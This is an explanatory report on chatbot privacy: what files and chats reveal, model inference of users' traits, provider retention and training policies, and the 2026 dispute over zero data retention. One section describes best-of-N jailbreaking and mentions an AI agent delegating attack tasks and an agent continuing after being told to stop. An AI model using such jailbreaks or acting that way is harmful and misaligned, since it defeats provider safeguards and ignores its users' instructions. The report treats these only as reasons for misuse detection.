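An uploaded file can contain information that its owner has forgotten or never saw. A Word document usually stores its author's name and when people worked on it. It also keeps comments, with their authors' names, and any text deleted while "track changes" was on. A phone photo often records where and when it was taken. In a PDF, a black rectangle over a patient number may hide it on the page but leave it in the underlying text, where extraction software could read it.

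It is often unclear whether the model gets all this. OpenAI extracts the text of Word files, but its guide doesn't specify whether that includes comments and deleted passages. The provider receives them either way, because the upload contains the whole file. Similarly, if a spreadsheet lists 5,000 customers in one sheet, the model gets at most 1,000 rows, but OpenAI's servers receive all 5,000. If an assistant can't answer a question about something in a file, that is therefore poor evidence that the company doesn't have it.

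Deleting the coordinates from a photo's metadata may not hide where it was taken. Mireshghallah and Li note that language models can work out precise locations from photos that look anonymous.

Much of the information in documents is also about other people. *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, a 2026 study of students, found that some treated information differently depending on whose it was. They tended to share sensitive details they thought the chatbot needed for a good answer, and the effort of removing details also affected their decisions. One student, who was searching a housing contract, thought details such as a phone number or a date of birth became riskier in combination. Avoiding such combinations is sensible, but it is harder with documents than with typed questions. The hospital letter, for example, puts the woman's name, date of birth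 and patient number together at the top of the page.

### What people tell chatbots

*Trust No Bot* (2024), by Mireshghallah and colleagues, was an early study of what people disclose in real conversations with ChatGPT. It found that personal disclosures were widespread and that software for detecting names, addresses and similar identifiers missed much of what was personal. Research of this kind has often relied on WildChat, a large public collection of chatbot conversations whose users knew that others would see what they wrote and may have held back. Most of them also tried the chatbot only once, so the collection can't show what one person reveals over a year.

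In newer studies, researchers pay people to donate their entire ChatGPT history. For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) collected 138,000 conversations from 300 people in the United States and four European countries, covering December 2022 to January 2026. Health was the most common topic, at 10.1%, followed by finance at 9.4%. Participants disclosed more over time. By mid-2025 most had revealed personal data, and the kinds of data had become more varied. In a survey, 45% said they used ChatGPT for medical advice.

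In a similar study, *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) found personal information in 34.5% of 1.24 million messages from users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. The median user first disclosed some within the first 14% of their history, so people seem to start sharing it early in their use of the service.

Both studies used language models to label the messages, which surely introduced some errors, and both relied on people willing to share their chats for money. People with very sensitive histories might well refuse, in which case the real shares would be higher. But Karnam and colleagues accepted only people with at least 100 conversations, who probably disclose more than occasional users do.

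These figures also cover only conversations, not the contents of attached files, although Karnam and colleagues offered participants another $3 to donate their uploads. An upload probably reveals more than a message on average, since few people would type out a whole hospital letter.

### What a model can guess from ordinary text

People can reveal personal information without stating it. Zaman and Garimella note that earlier research found language models could infer personal traits from public Reddit profiles with high accuracy. They wanted to know whether the same was possible from chat histories with the obvious clues removed.

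A language model first removed messages in which users stated details such as their age, gender, religion or family role ("as a single mother"). Llama-3.3-70B, a freely downloadable model, then read the rest of each person's history and guessed their country, gender and age bracket. The researchers compared its guesses with what 1,057 users had reported about themselves. They used the weighted F1 score, which accounts for both wrong guesses and missed members of each group. A perfect score is 1.

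| Trait | Weighted F1 score |
|---|---|
| Country | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.76 |
| Age bracket | 0.51 |

All three scores were well above those of simple methods such as always guessing the largest group. For country and gender, the first 5% of a person's history contained most of the signal.

The score for country may be less impressive than it looks. The filter mainly targeted other kinds of statement, and the paper's description of its methods doesn't make clear whether place names were removed from the text the model read. It is easy to guess the country of someone who writes in Portuguese and asks about buses in São Paulo. The score for gender is harder to explain this way, because the filter did target statements about gender.

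The model tended to associate technical topics with men, technical skill with Westerners, fluent English with Americans and current interests with young people. As a result, it labelled half of the women as men, misidentified about a quarter of the Nigerians and half of the Pakistanis, and correctly identified no one aged 45 or over. Llama-3.3-70B is far behind the best models of late 2026, so a stronger model would probably do better, though it might well share some of these stereotypes.

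People outside the provider can make such guesses too. Du and colleagues describe how an attacker could simply ask a language model to infer things about someone from their public posts, and anyone who obtains a set of "anonymized" chats could do the same. Even a wrong guess can affect the person it is about, because a company that acts on it may show a 50-year-old woman offers chosen for a 25-year-old man.

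Search engines have held comparable information about people for decades. Zaman and Garimella compared chats with searches for 212 of the Indian participants, who also donated their Google searches and YouTube histories. Searches were better for inferring religion and income, while chats were better for inferring age, education and how the person had voted.

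## How long providers keep prompts, audio and files

How long providers keep prompts, audio and files depends heavily on the product, and on choices that an app developer or employer makes without the user seeing them. As of 2026, providers usually keep content that businesses send through an API for 30 days. Many exceptions last for years, and uploaded files often have no set deletion date.

### Two kinds of storage

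OpenAI stores two kinds of data for API customers. One is abuse monitoring logs, which it keeps to detect misuse. These logs can contain prompts and replies, as well as labels that OpenAI's software adds, such as a score for how dangerous a request looked. As of November 2026, OpenAI keeps them for up to 30 days by default, but it can keep them longer if the law requires it or if that is "reasonably necessary" to protect its services or other people.

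Application state is content that a feature will need later, and how long it lasts depends on the feature. When a model answers aloud, OpenAI may keep the audio for an hour so that the conversation can continue. The result of a background job stays on disk for about ten minutes so the app can collect it.

The same words can be in both kinds of storage, each with its own retention period. If a developer deletes an uploaded letter after a week, a log entry from a question about the letter may still be kept for another three weeks. Saved conversations are an exception. OpenAI keeps even the monitoring copy until someone deletes the conversation, so it may keep that copy indefinitely.

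Anthropic's rules for business customers are in two documents, Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* and Anthropic's *API and data retention*. Here is how they compare with OpenAI's:

| Content sent through the API | OpenAI, November 2026 | Anthropic, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and replies | Up to 30 days in monitoring logs; one common interface also saves replies for at least 30 days unless the developer turns this off | Deleted within 30 days |
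| Uploaded files | Until deleted, or until a preset expiry date | Until deleted |
| Stored sessions with AI agents | Until deleted | Until deleted |
| Batches (requests processed later in bulk) | Until deleted | 29 days |
| Content flagged as breaking the rules | Longer than 30 days if reasonably necessary | Up to 2 years |

The two companies' policies look similar except in the last row, which covers flagged content. Anthropic sets a limit on how long it keeps this content, while OpenAI's wording leaves the period open. When Anthropic's safety software flags a chat, the company also keeps the software's scores for up to seven years. The scores can therefore remain for five years after the chat is deleted, when nobody can check whether the software was right.

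### One voice assistant, built two ways

Storage also depends on how the developer built the product. Suppose the woman with the hospital letter uses a voice assistant that a small company built on OpenAI's API. She asks it aloud whether she should get tested for her mother's illness, and it answers aloud. The company could have used either design described earlier, a chain of separate programs or one model that takes in sound directly.

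In the chain, the app makes a separate call to OpenAI for each of the three steps. In the other version, the app opens a connection to OpenAI's "realtime" interface and streams her voice straight to the model. OpenAI's default periods, as of November 2026, are these:

| Call | What OpenAI receives | Monitoring log | Application state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain: transcription | Her recording | None | None |
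| Chain: language model | Her question as text | Up to 30 days | At least 30 days, or none if the developer turns saving off |
| Chain: speech | The reply as text | Up to 30 days | None |
| Realtime | Her voice | Up to 30 days | None |

With the chain, OpenAI doesn't keep the recording of her voice after transcribing it. It may keep the words for a month, and the reply can end up in two logs because the app sends it back to OpenAI to be read aloud. With the realtime version there is only one log, but the prompt in it is her speech. OpenAI says its logs contain "prompts and responses" without distinguishing sound from text, so a cautious developer would assume they could include the recording. A recording reveals more about a person than a transcript, so the older chain design seems better for her here, even though it leaves more log entries.

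This advantage depends on the word "None" in one row of the documentation. The same document includes a general statement that OpenAI generates monitoring logs for all API use, which is hard to reconcile with that row. The specific entry presumably overrides the general statement, but a developer who wants to promise users that nobody stores their voice would be wise to get this confirmed in writing.

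Whether the language model's replies are saved also depends on the interface. The table covers the case where the developer uses OpenAI's Responses interface, which saves replies by default. An older interface, Chat Completions, normally doesn't. A developer who copied an example from a tutorial might never have thought about the difference.

Suppose she also uploads her letter on December 1, and the developer stores it as a file and indexes it so that the assistant can search it. By December 31, the log entries from that day should be gone. The saved reply may still be there, because "at least 30 days" sets no maximum. The file and the index will still be there, and will remain the following December if the developer sets no expiry date and doesn't delete them. If the developer deletes the index, OpenAI removes it from its servers 30 days later.

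Providers mostly delete the spoken question within weeks, even though it feels more intimate to share than the letter. They can keep the letter, which has her name and patient number at the top, indefinitely.

### Personal accounts and chats that seem temporary

People with personal accounts mostly want to return to their old chats, so the provider stores them as part of the product. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) introduced a five-year retention period for users of Claude's Free, Pro and Max plans who let the company train models on their chats. The same terms cover Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, when used through one of those accounts. A programmer who uses a personal subscription at work therefore puts the employer's code under consumer terms.

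As of October 2026, Amazon keeps transcripts of Alexa requests for a while even if the customer has chosen the strictest setting for recordings. For most purposes, such as finding out that someone in the household asked about a test result, the transcript is as useful as the recording.

Many chatbots also have a temporary or incognito mode, whose name can mislead because the text may stay on the provider's servers for weeks, as with an ordinary API request. In business versions of Claude, Anthropic automatically deletes incognito chats within 30 days, unless its software has flagged them as breaking the usage policy. The mode is still useful to people who share a screen with colleagues or don't want old chats cluttering the list.

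### Zero data retention

Some organizations can't accept even 30 days of storage. A law firm may have promised its clients that no outside company will store their documents, and a bank has to account for every copy of its customers' data. Zero data retention (ZDR) is meant for these organizations. The provider processes a request, returns the reply and stores neither.

OpenAI must approve each organization that wants zero data retention (ZDR), and the organization must accept extra requirements and take responsibility for making sure its users follow OpenAI's rules. Anthropic also offers ZDR to some enterprise API customers, subject to its approval. A one-person company with an app that explains medical letters may well not have it. Consumers can't buy it. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, ZDR has never applied to ChatGPT's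 Free, Go, Plus or Pro plans. Anthropic excludes its own consumer plans too.

OpenAI offers a weaker form of zero data retention (ZDR) called Modified Abuse Monitoring. It removes customers' content from the monitoring logs, but features that store application state, such as saved replies, still work. Under ZDR, OpenAI also ignores any instruction from the developer's software to save a reply. A developer who says OpenAI "doesn't log" its users' content could mean either arrangement, and under Modified Abuse Monitoring, OpenAI may still hold saved replies.

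#### Features that fall outside it

Even an approved customer has ZDR only for some features. Features that exist to store content are excluded because they couldn't work otherwise. OpenAI's exclusions include uploaded files, search indexes, saved conversations, batches and stored agents. Anthropic's include uploaded files, batches, the containers in which Claude runs code (kept for up to 30 days) and hosted agents, whose transcripts stay until the customer deletes them. Anthropic says customers who use such a feature are choosing to "step outside" the ZDR arrangement for that data.

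The developer decides whether Anthropic keeps a file, though, and can easily choose retention by accident. If a customer with a zero data retention agreement attaches the woman's letter directly to a request, Anthropic stores nothing afterwards. If a programmer on the same team uploads it through the file feature to avoid resending it with every question, Anthropic keeps it until somebody deletes it. The app looks the same to her either way, and in both cases the company could truthfully say it has such an agreement with Anthropic.

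A zero data retention (ZDR) agreement may not cover every product a company uses. Anthropic's ordinary chat products for companies, Claude Team and Claude Enterprise, don't qualify, although Claude Code can when a company uses it through Claude Enterprise. An employee whose company has ZDR may therefore be using a chat product that the agreement doesn't cover.

Anthropic doesn't let customers with zero data retention (ZDR) call its API directly from a web browser, so a web app has to send the text through its own server, which is good security practice anyway. The developer's server therefore handles all the text, and ZDR doesn't cover what that server logs. ZDR also doesn't cover outside tools that the model calls, such as a search service.

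Some data can remain even where ZDR applies. OpenAI's prompt cache, the tables of numbers that save the model from processing the same text twice, may stay on the machine in encrypted form for up to 24 hours. When a developer asks Claude to answer in a fixed format, Anthropic stores the format, but not the content, for up to 24 hours after its last use. Both exceptions seem minor as long as developers don't put patients' names in the format itself, which Anthropic warns its healthcare customers against doing.

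#### Exceptions for law and misuse

The bigger exceptions to zero data retention (ZDR) agreements are for legal duties and suspected misuse. If Anthropic's software flags a session as breaking its usage policy, the company may keep the prompts and replies for up to two years. It also keeps the results of its safety checks for every ZDR customer, which include some information about the text but not the text itself.

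OpenAI scans images and files when they arrive and keeps any image that the software flags as possible child sexual abuse material, so that a person can review it. This exception applies under every retention arrangement, including zero data retention (ZDR). US law requires OpenAI to report apparent material of this kind, so it would be hard to design a service without the exception. If the software wrongly flagged a photo of a toddler's rash that a parent had sent to a clinic's app, OpenAI could keep the photo and a stranger could see it.

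Few users will ever meet these exceptions. They do show that "zero" describes the normal case, and that software decides which cases are normal.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Until mid-2026, approved customers could get zero data retention (ZDR) with the best models available. Anthropic changed this on June 9 with a rule for "covered models", its term for its "Mythos-class" models and any later ones of similar ability. The first were Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 has extra protections against misuse in hacking and biology so that Anthropic could offer it more widely.

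Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Anthropic, or the cloud company through which a customer buys Claude, keeps every prompt and reply for 30 days. Nothing changed for consumers and most businesses, because Anthropic was already storing their content. The rule affected only organizations with zero data retention (ZDR), which had to turn storage on before they could use the new models. They could do this for a single workspace and keep ZDR in the others, which could use only older models.

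Anthropic's reason was that some attacks can't be detected from any single request. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one gets past the model's defenses. If, for example, each variation had a 0.5% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one of 300 would succeed is 78%. A filter that checks each request separately would have to block all 300. Software that can search a month of stored prompts would find 300 nearly identical ones from the same customer, a pattern that is hard to mistake for ordinary work.

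The same applies to slower operations, such as state espionage or data theft for blackmail. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic's Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* repeats an example given to Axios, in which a user asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. Each question alone could come from someone whose job is to defend the company.

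Later events gave this argument some support. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation from Anthropic's September threat report that targeted about 50 organizations. An AI agent passed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen passwords and keys from one session to the next. Anthropic also worries about attackers who use a customer's stolen credentials, since their traffic seems to come from a respectable company.

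To limit the harm from storing so much, Anthropic added several protections:

- By default, no employee can read the stored conversations.
- Human review is possible only through a controlled route, for example after software has flagged something, and only for a small group of approved reviewers.
- A log that the reviewers can't alter records every time they look.
- Deletion after 30 days is automatic, except for flagged content and anything the law requires Anthropic to keep.
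- Eligible customers can encrypt the data with keys that they manage.

These are stronger than what most companies offer for ordinary logs. But the words "for example" mean that a flag is only one possible reason for a person to read the content.

### Why customers objected

According to Channel Insider, Anthropic predicted in one of its risk reports that customers used to zero data retention would dislike the rule.

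According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026), the objections were mostly about obligations to other people. A bank that lets a new company store its data has to notify its own customers, change contracts and audit that company. Some material, such as privileged legal documents or drug safety reports, may be read only by people with the right clearance, which a reviewer at Anthropic doesn't have. Anthropic says customers generally accepted the security argument but still found it difficult to use the models.

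This is Anthropic's own account, written to introduce the solution, so it probably makes the discussions sound more harmonious than they were. But the objections are believable because they don't depend on distrust. Even a hospital that was certain Anthropic would never misuse a patient's letter couldn't send it if it had promised the patient that no outside company would keep it.

Anthropic also said it didn't want the data for training and has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission. This addresses a suspicion many customers probably had, but not the objection to storing the data.

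### OpenAI's alternative

On August 19, OpenAI announced that it would keep offering zero data retention (ZDR) with its most capable models. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI accepts Anthropic's main point that some serious risks show up only across several interactions, and adds the example of an AI agent that keeps acting after its user has told it to stop. OpenAI's proposed solution, Private Safety Processing, leaves the content where OpenAI's staff can't read it.

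In rough outline, the customer stores its prompts and replies on infrastructure it controls, or on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys that only the customer has. OpenAI's software looks for patterns across the stored requests. If it finds one, OpenAI receives a short signal giving the type and seriousness of the activity, while the customer receives the full alert. Even then, OpenAI's staff don't see the content. A customer who thinks the alert is wrong can choose to send OpenAI the relevant material in an appeal.

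Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's system with Anthropic's data-logging rule, and the timing suited OpenAI well. OpenAI's announcement mentioned recent models that had required customers to let the provider keep sensitive content, but it didn't name anyone. At that point OpenAI was testing the system with early customers and had not yet published the technical details.

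In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a Chinese trade report, Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, argues that no system can detect behavior over time unless it keeps some record from that time. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore disagreed mainly about who should hold the evidence. Anthropic wanted to keep enough content to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI wanted to keep the alert and leave the case evidence with the customer.

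Gogia had no doubt that such a system could be built, since security companies have worked with derived signals for decades. The difficulty is checking it. A bank can confirm that the stored prompts are in its own account, but it is harder to confirm that the software reading them sends back only a category and a severity level.

The customer also takes over the job of investigating alerts. A large bank has a security team for this, but a medium-sized company alerted to suspicious activity across 40 sessions may have nobody who can tell whether it was an attack. OpenAI has seen many more attacks, but it can't investigate unless the company hands over the data.

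### Anthropic changes course

Less than two weeks later, on September 1, Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. It says it designed the system with more than 100 customers, including a group that represents the security chiefs of the largest US banks. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* notes that business customers bring in most of Anthropic's revenue and that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public.

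Customers still have to store their content where Anthropic's software can check it, as The Stack observed, but they can use their own cloud accounts. The table compares the three arrangements.

| | Anthropic's June rule | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the content is | With Anthropic or the cloud company that sells the model | With the customer, or with OpenAI under the customer's keys | In the customer's cloud account |
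| Can the provider's staff read it? | Yes, a few approved reviewers | No, apart from suspected child abuse images | No |
| Who investigates? | Anthropic | The customer; OpenAI gets the type and severity | The customer |

The new system was not ready in September, so eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with ordinary ZDR until it was. That meant Anthropic temporarily gave up the monitoring it had called necessary in June, perhaps because it judged that large, well-known companies posed little risk for a few months. According to HKU SPACE's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 on AWS*, a repost of an AWS text, the exemption covers "internal use" through December 31, 2026. This seems to mean employees using Claude at work and may well exclude apps offered to the public.

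The June rule still applies to customers who don't qualify. On Amazon's Bedrock service, for example, they must let AWS keep their prompts and replies for human safety review, although AWS doesn't have to share them with Anthropic. There, the people who might read the woman's letter work for Amazon, whose name may not appear in the app.

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards entered public beta in late November. Pogorelec reports that its alerts contain no prompts or replies, that staff at Anthropic and the cloud companies cannot review the content, and that nobody uses the content to train models or safety filters. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but the customer pays the cloud company for storage.

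People whose information is in those prompts benefit because the AI provider no longer keeps a readable copy. But under both new systems, a copy has to exist for a time, either in storage that the business controls or, as an option at OpenAI, on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with the business's keys. Under the old form of ZDR, the prompt about the woman's letter could be gone everywhere once the reply had arrived, if the developer kept nothing either. Now the business's own administrators might read it, and so might anyone who broke into its storage or stole its keys. A user could easily take "zero data retention" to mean that nobody keeps a copy, when it now means that the provider keeps no readable copy.

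### What OpenAI can still require

OpenAI's announcement suggested a sharper contrast with Anthropic than its terms do. As of November 2026, the terms allow OpenAI to make particular models unavailable under zero data retention (ZDR) for particular customers after notifying them in writing. OpenAI can then move those customers to one of two arrangements.

In the first, "Private Retention with Private Safety Processing" (formerly "Eyes Off"), OpenAI stores the customer's content in encrypted monitoring logs on infrastructure it manages. People don't review the content unless the law requires them to.

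The second is called "Safety Retention", and OpenAI can impose it if reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". OpenAI may then keep content that its software flags as a possible violation, and its staff may read it. Unflagged content stays under the customer's usual terms.

Safety Retention applies only to customers whom OpenAI has singled out, whereas Anthropic's June rule covered everyone who used the models. But for those customers, like Anthropic's rule, it allows the provider to keep sensitive content and a person at the provider to look at it, which OpenAI's August announcement presented as unnecessary. OpenAI probably needs some power of this kind to investigate suspected attackers. A hospital choosing between the two providers should still read these clauses before concluding that OpenAI will never hold its patients' data.

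### What deletion removes

When a user deletes a conversation in Claude's business products, Anthropic removes it from the chat history immediately and from its storage systems within 30 days. Some copies are deleted on other schedules.

Suppose the woman uploads her letter to her employer's Claude account on March 1, 2027, gives the answer a thumbs-down because it misread a number, and deletes the chat the next day. Under the rules of June 2026, this would happen:

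- The chat leaves her history on March 2 and Anthropic's storage by April 1.
- The data associated with her thumbs-down stays for five years, until 2032. If that includes the conversation she was rating, as seems likely, so does the letter's content.
- If safety software flagged the chat, Anthropic may keep the text until 2029 and the score until 2034.

Pressing thumbs-down feels like commenting on the software, but it can add almost five years to the time the provider keeps the data. Somebody who has just discussed a medical result might prefer not to use the rating buttons.

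When a user deletes a letter in an app built on OpenAI's API, the developer's code determines what is erased. The app might remove the letter from its own database but leave the uploaded file at OpenAI. A thorough developer would also delete that file, the search index and any saved conversation, but would still have to wait for OpenAI's monitoring logs to expire. If the assistant had sent part of the letter to an outside tool, the tool's owner would have a copy of that part under its own rules.

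Deleting Alexa recordings and transcripts can leave notes and preferences behind. Chats selected for human review may follow a separate deletion schedule, and a court can order a company to keep data its users have deleted. Deletion is still worthwhile because most stored content falls under none of these exceptions and is removed within about a month. It is most useful for files, which providers otherwise have no reason to remove.

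## When user content trains models and what a model can repeat

A provider may also train models on the conversations it stores, depending mostly on the type of account. People with personal accounts usually have to opt out to prevent this, while businesses usually have to opt in first.

### Defaults for each kind of account

According to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, as of November 2026 the "Improve the model for everyone" setting is on by default for personal Free, Plus and Pro accounts. Users can turn it off without losing their chat history.

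Under the October 2026 version of Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, a single setting, "Keep activity", both saves a person's chats and allows Google to train on them. In 2025 it was on by default for adults, according to Mireshghallah and Li. Users who turn it off lose their chat history for new chats and can no longer connect Gemini to Gmail or Google Docs, so they give up more by refusing training than ChatGPT users do.

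As of December 2025, Microsoft trained on conversations with its consumer Copilot unless the user opted out, but not on the contents of uploaded files. However, if a user uploads a hospital letter and Copilot explains the test result, the explanation is part of the conversation, so Microsoft may train on it. Microsoft says it first removes names, contact details and sensitive personal data, so it is hard to know how much of the explanation would be left.

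Anthropic trains Claude on consumers' chats if the user's setting allows it, but does not train on business content by default, according to the consumer and business versions of its *Is my data used for model training?*

App developers who use a free API can get the weakest privacy terms. The 2024 version of Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* lets Google use anything developers send through the unpaid service to improve its products and machine-learning technologies. Google warns these developers not to send sensitive, confidential or personal information. It doesn't use paying developers' prompts or replies this way. An automated summary by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks terms of service, suggests that this distinction still applied in May 2026.

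The 2024 terms also require developers to use the paid service for apps they offer in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. If the developer of the letter app follows that rule but uses the free service elsewhere, Google can train on an American patient's letter but not on a German patient's, and neither patient could tell this from the app.

By default, OpenAI doesn't train on data sent through its paid API, but organizations can choose to share their API traffic for training if they confirm that they have the necessary permissions. Mireshghallah and Li report that OpenAI has offered developers free daily tokens in return. People who use a developer's app therefore have to trust that the developer hasn't opted in.

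| Account or service | Does the provider train on text by default? | Terms as of |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Yes | November 2026 |
| OpenAI, business plans and API | No | November 2026 |
| Google, Gemini with a personal account | Yes, while Keep activity is on | October 2026 |
| Google, paid Gemini API | No | May 2024 |
| Google, unpaid Gemini API | Yes, except in the EEA, Switzerland and the UK | May 2024 |
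| Microsoft, consumer Copilot | Yes, apart from uploaded files | December 2025 |
| Anthropic, Claude Free, Pro and Max | If the user's setting allows it | August 2026 |
| Anthropic, business plans and API | No | April 2026 |

A Stanford study of six American developers' policies also found, in 2025, that all six trained on users' chats by default.

### What an opt-out leaves in place

Providers treat older chats differently when a user opts out of training. OpenAI's promise not to train on a user's chats covers only new conversations, according to the August 2026 version of *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Microsoft also excludes past conversations, and the change takes effect within 30 days. As of May 2026, Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* says that the company stops using stored chats in future training runs, but that they remain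 in runs that have already started and in finished models.

If a ChatGPT user rates a response thumbs up or thumbs down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out of training. Anthropic may do the same with rated conversations, including those from business accounts.

When a user with the Keep activity setting off sends feedback, Google also collects the last 24 hours of chats, along with any uploads and data from connected apps. If the woman asked about her letter in the morning and sent feedback about a bad recipe in the afternoon, Google could get the letter too.

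Mireshghallah and Li describe these buttons as a form of automatic consent. They add that ChatGPT sometimes shows two answers and asks which is better, and that choosing one also records the conversation. Engineers need to see a conversation to understand why someone disliked an answer, but they could do so without training on it.

Some other uses also continue after a user has refused:

- Anthropic may use chats that its safety software has flagged to train the models that enforce its rules.
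- OpenAI may train on a personal user's sessions in Daybreak, a program that gives approved people access to its models for sensitive security work.
- Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, has a separate switch for whether OpenAI can train on the wider contents of a user's coding environment.
- Google may turn chats into anonymized data and use that to improve its services, whatever the user's Gemini settings.

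For a single sensitive conversation, a temporary chat is simpler than checking all these settings. OpenAI and Google don't train on temporary chats, and Anthropic doesn't use incognito chats to improve Claude. But if a ChatGPT user later saves the temporary chat, it becomes an ordinary one.

### Separate rules for voice

A provider can train on both the recording and the transcript of a spoken request. Several providers ask permission before training on the recording but train on the transcript by default. The table compares the terms in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Voice*, Mistral AI's *Do you use my voice messages to train your models?*, Anthropic's *What personal data is collected when using dictation*, Amazon's Alexa privacy page, and the Google and Microsoft documents already mentioned. Mistral AI is a French company whose chatbot is called Le Chat.

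| Consumer service | Does the recording train models? | Does the transcript? | Terms as of |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ChatGPT Voice | Only if the user turns this on | Yes, unless the user opts out | October 2026 |
| Google, Gemini | Only if the user turns this on | Yes, while Keep activity is on | October 2026 |
| Microsoft, Copilot | Yes, unless the user opts out | Yes, unless the user opts out | December 2025 |
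| Amazon, Alexa | Yes, unless the customer chooses not to save recordings | Amazon uses it to improve services | October 2026 |
| Mistral AI, Le Chat | Yes, unless the user opts out | Yes, unless the user opts out | April 2026 |
| Anthropic, dictation to Claude | No | If the user's setting allows it | April 2026 |

If a user tells ChatGPT aloud about her mother's illness, OpenAI won't train on the sound of her voice unless she has agreed, but it may train on every word she said. The consent rule mainly protects what only a recording reveals, such as her accent or the shake in her voice.

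A ChatGPT user who has shared recordings can later turn sharing off, but OpenAI may keep using clips it has already separated from their account. The same setting covers dictation, according to OpenAI's *Voice Dictation*. If a Google user turns on the equivalent setting, Google may train on recordings already stored in the account as well as future ones.

Accidental activations can become training data too. If Gemini responds to a noise that resembles "Hey Google", Google treats the recording like any other request. It also uses transcripts of accidental recordings to reduce such mistakes. Engineers need examples of these mistakes to prevent them, but the examples consist of speech that nobody meant to send.

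Copilot has separate switches for training on text and voice, so opting out of one does not opt a user out of the other. The default for voice may also depend on the version of Copilot. A guide by Brink on a Windows forum lists it as off in one version and on in another.

Training defaults can also reverse, so users who have checked a policy once may need to check it again. In November 2025, Mistral AI's *Are my voice messages private?* stated that the company would not train on voice messages from any plan unless the user rated a transcription. By April 2026, Mistral could train its models on recordings from Free, Pro and Student accounts by default.

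Anthropic's promise not to train on a user's voice appears in its pages on dictation, which lets the user speak a prompt and get a text reply from Claude. It would be risky to assume that the promise also covers Claude's two-way voice mode.

### Anthropic's change of August 2025

Anthropic used to be an exception. According to Mireshghallah and Li, it didn't train its models on consumers' chats unless users had reported the material to the company. On August 28, 2025, Anthropic announced that users of Claude's Free, Pro and Max plans would have to choose whether to allow training on their chats. Those who allowed it also accepted the five-year retention period, while the rest kept the 30-day one.

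Existing users originally had until September 28 to decide. Anthropic extended the deadline to October 8, according to its *Updates to our Privacy Policy*. After that, users had to choose before they could continue using Claude.

The choice also covered old chats that a user resumed. Since Anthropic may use the "entire related conversation", a short follow-up question could make a conversation from the previous year available for training.

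Anthropic said real conversations would help it build safety software that catches more scams and abuse while flagging fewer harmless chats, and would make later models better at coding, analysis and reasoning. Both reasons are plausible, because a company can learn more about how people use and misuse its product from their chats than from public web pages. Anthropic explained the five-year retention period only briefly, saying it would support model development and safety work.

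Critics focused on the pop-up. A news report, *Anthropic will start training its AI models on chat transcripts*, describes a large heading about updated terms and a big black "Accept" button. The switch that allowed training was below the button in smaller print, and Anthropic had preset it to "On". The report raised the concern that many people would press "Accept" without reading. ICAI's *Anthropic’s Claude to Begin AI Training on User Chats by Default* describes the same design and a "Not now" button that postponed the decision.

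Anthropic presented this as giving users a choice, while the law firm Goldfarb's *Updates to Anthropic’s Claude AI Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) told clients that Anthropic could now use their data by default unless they opted out. Goldfarb's description fits the pop-up better. A user who pressed the most prominent button agreed to both the new terms and the training, and had to notice a smaller control to refuse the training. Anthropic did at least show every existing user the question, which is better than only changing a policy page. It could have shown two equally large buttons, "allow" and "don't allow", and fewer people would probably have allowed the training.

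### How a chat changes a model

A company first trains a large language model on an enormous collection of text, mostly from the web, in a stage called pre-training. In the next stage, called fine-tuning, it trains the model further on a smaller, more carefully chosen collection so that it answers questions well. Users' chats can be used in fine-tuning in several ways.

Companies can use conversations to train a model through example replies. Google's reviewers suggest better answers to real chats, and Google uses the suggestions to improve its models. The model learns to give the better answer to similar questions. Companies can also use ratings. If users prefer one of two replies, training can make the model more likely to write replies like it. Companies can also train directly on conversations, and OpenAI says that ChatGPT improves by "further training on the conversations people have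 with it".

In the first method, engineers often train the model to predict only the reply, not the user's message. This wouldn't necessarily stop the model from learning the woman's medical details, because a good reply to her question would probably repeat the main finding, and the model would be trained to write that reply.

Providers try to remove personal details before training on user content. According to Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*, the company separates chats from the user's ID, such as an email address, and filters or obscures sensitive data. Separating a chat from an account does not remove a name at the top of an uploaded letter, so the filter has to catch it. *Trust No Bot* found that such filters miss some personal details.

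Training consists of a very large number of small corrections. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software then adjusts the model's parameters so that the token that actually came next becomes slightly more probable. Usually this teaches general patterns, such as that "Dear" often comes before a name. But if the model gets enough corrections from the same passage, each token in that passage can become almost certain given the ones before it. The model can then write out the whole passage, which researchers call memorization.

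The probability that a model reproduces a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Suppose the passage has 50 tokens:

| Probability of each correct token | Probability of the whole passage |
|---|---|
| 50% | About 1 in a quadrillion |
| 90% | About 1 in 190 |
| 99% | About 60% |

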